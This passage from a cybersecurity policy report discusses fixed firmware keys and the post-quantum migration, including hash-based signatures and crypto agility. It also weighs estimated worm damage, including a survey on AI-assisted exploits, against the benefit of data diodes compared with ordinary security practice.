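- **Only the key is replaceable.** Some chips have spare fuses for new keys. These help if a thief steals the old key, as happened to MSI, but the new key still has to use the scheme that the program in ROM understands.
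- **Neither is replaceable.** The owner can replace the chip, keep attackers away from it with other barriers, or accept the risk.

The NSA warned that such protections can be hard to change in equipment already in use, and told operators to plan for "hardware replacement when necessary" (Croucher, 2026, *America has a digital asbestos problem*). It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. A June 2026 executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for important federal systems but no equivalent timetable for utilities or hospitals (Croucher, 2026).

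In 2024, the White House made a preliminary estimate that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. Croucher reports that a significant share was for replacing systems that could not be upgraded, including some with cryptography built into the hardware. The estimate covers all uses of cryptography, so replacing fixed firmware keys would account for only part of it. It also excludes private infrastructure, and CISA has warned that the controls of power grids and waterworks may be among the last to change.

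TPMs have the same problem. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA with 2,048-bit keys and one elliptic curve, P-256. If someone could break those schemes cheaply, malware could forge an attestation report for an infected machine. Garrett still sees a case for keeping keys in an old TPM, because extracting a key from the chip probably costs up to a few tens of thousands of dollars, whereas malware can copy a modern key from a disk for almost nothing.

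A mask ROM, a physical write switch and a data diode do not check signatures, so a mathematical discovery that lets attackers forge signatures cannot defeat them. An owner who cannot replace a controller's fixed key may be able to protect its firmware with a switch, or use a diode to keep attackers from reaching the controller. Buyers had little reason to think about this advantage over signed updates until recently, and it partly makes up for the cost of the visits.

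Hash-based signatures are one suitable choice for new devices. Their security rests only on a hash function like the ones in measured boot. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) explains that NIST recommends two such schemes, XMSS and LMS, for long-term uses that need protection from quantum computers. Each key can sign only a limited number of times. A manufacturer that released monthly firmware for 20 products would use up a 1,024-signature key in a little over four years. Larger keys allow more than a million signatures but take more work to create. The signer must also record exactly which parts of the key have been used, because using the same part twice can let an attacker forge a signature.

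*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* notes that the NSA treats firmware signing as a priority in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum signatures are larger than the old ones, so small devices with limited memory need particular care. The IETF, which writes internet standards, has draft guidance on checking these signatures in such devices during start-up, updates and attestation.

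Burning in a newer key is not a permanent fix. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards. Croucher quotes the technology chief of the UK's NCSC as saying that a practical version would need resources far beyond any realistic future computer, and NIST remains confident in the standard. Even so, no single scheme can safely be assumed to last for the 20-year life of a controller. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without interrupting operations. This agility requires leaving something changeable, which conflicts directly with a fixed root of trust.

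The change will also be slow. According to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), the NSA's six steps will take months to years, and some can't start until others are finished. For example, an organisation has to set up new signing authorities before it can issue certificates from them. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need.

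### Damage estimates and the missing benefit figure

An owner deciding whether the protections are worthwhile would want to know how much damage the hardware prevents. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, have made the most detailed estimate of the damage from worms. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worse versions of either attack might have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine.

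Between July 2025 and January 2026, they also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, in waves of 17 to 21 respondents. They asked respondents to imagine that three months and AI's help would be enough for a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an "elite exploit", which takes over widely used software without any action by the victim.

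In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In a separate risk model that counted only the first major worm, the increase was $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti describe these results as order-of-magnitude guides, which seems right for such a small sample.

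The survey is also already dated. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative. In their view, nobody had yet reached that level, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

These estimates are about people who use AI to write a conventional worm like WannaCry. An AI worm might cause more damage because it can adapt, or less because it is slow and needs GPUs.

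To estimate the benefit of hardware protection, an analyst would have to multiply total damage by the share that occurs at sites that could install the hardware, and then by the fraction the hardware would prevent there. If total damage is $10 billion a year, 5% of it occurs at such sites, and the hardware prevents a tenth of that, the benefit is $50 million a year. If the share is 30% and the hardware prevents half, the benefit is $1.5 billion. Nobody has measured either proportion, so both estimates would be defensible even if total damage were known exactly, although the second is 30 times the first.

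The two worms of 2017 also suggest that the benefit would differ greatly between mechanisms, so a single figure for "hardware protection" would be misleading. Both worms did their damage by encrypting or overwriting data on writable disks. Locked firmware would have prevented almost none of that damage, whereas an outward-only diode could have kept either worm from entering a plant through the link it protected.

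### What else the money could buy

An owner might get more protection by spending the same money on ordinary security. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. NotPetya used the same flaw but also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so installing the patch was not always enough. Limiting administrators' accounts and dividing the network into sections would also have slowed it.

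In November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A utility with no security budget should therefore start with good security practice before it considers an expensive gateway.

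The comparison is limited because the NCSC was describing attacks that people carried out with AI tools, not self-spreading worms. It can also judge only the attacks it has seen, which are less likely to include well-hidden ones. And unlike a diode, which keeps working when the administrator is away, ordinary practice depends on people doing many things correctly every week, which becomes harder as the time available for patching shrinks.

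The share of attacks prevented may also differ greatly from the share of damage prevented. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, good practice stops 98 that would have cost $50,000 each, but the other two each shut down a plant and cost $10 million. Good practice has then saved $4.9 million, but $20 million of damage remains. An owner with dangerous machinery may sensibly buy a diode to guard against those two attacks, provided the plant has already dealt with the other 98.
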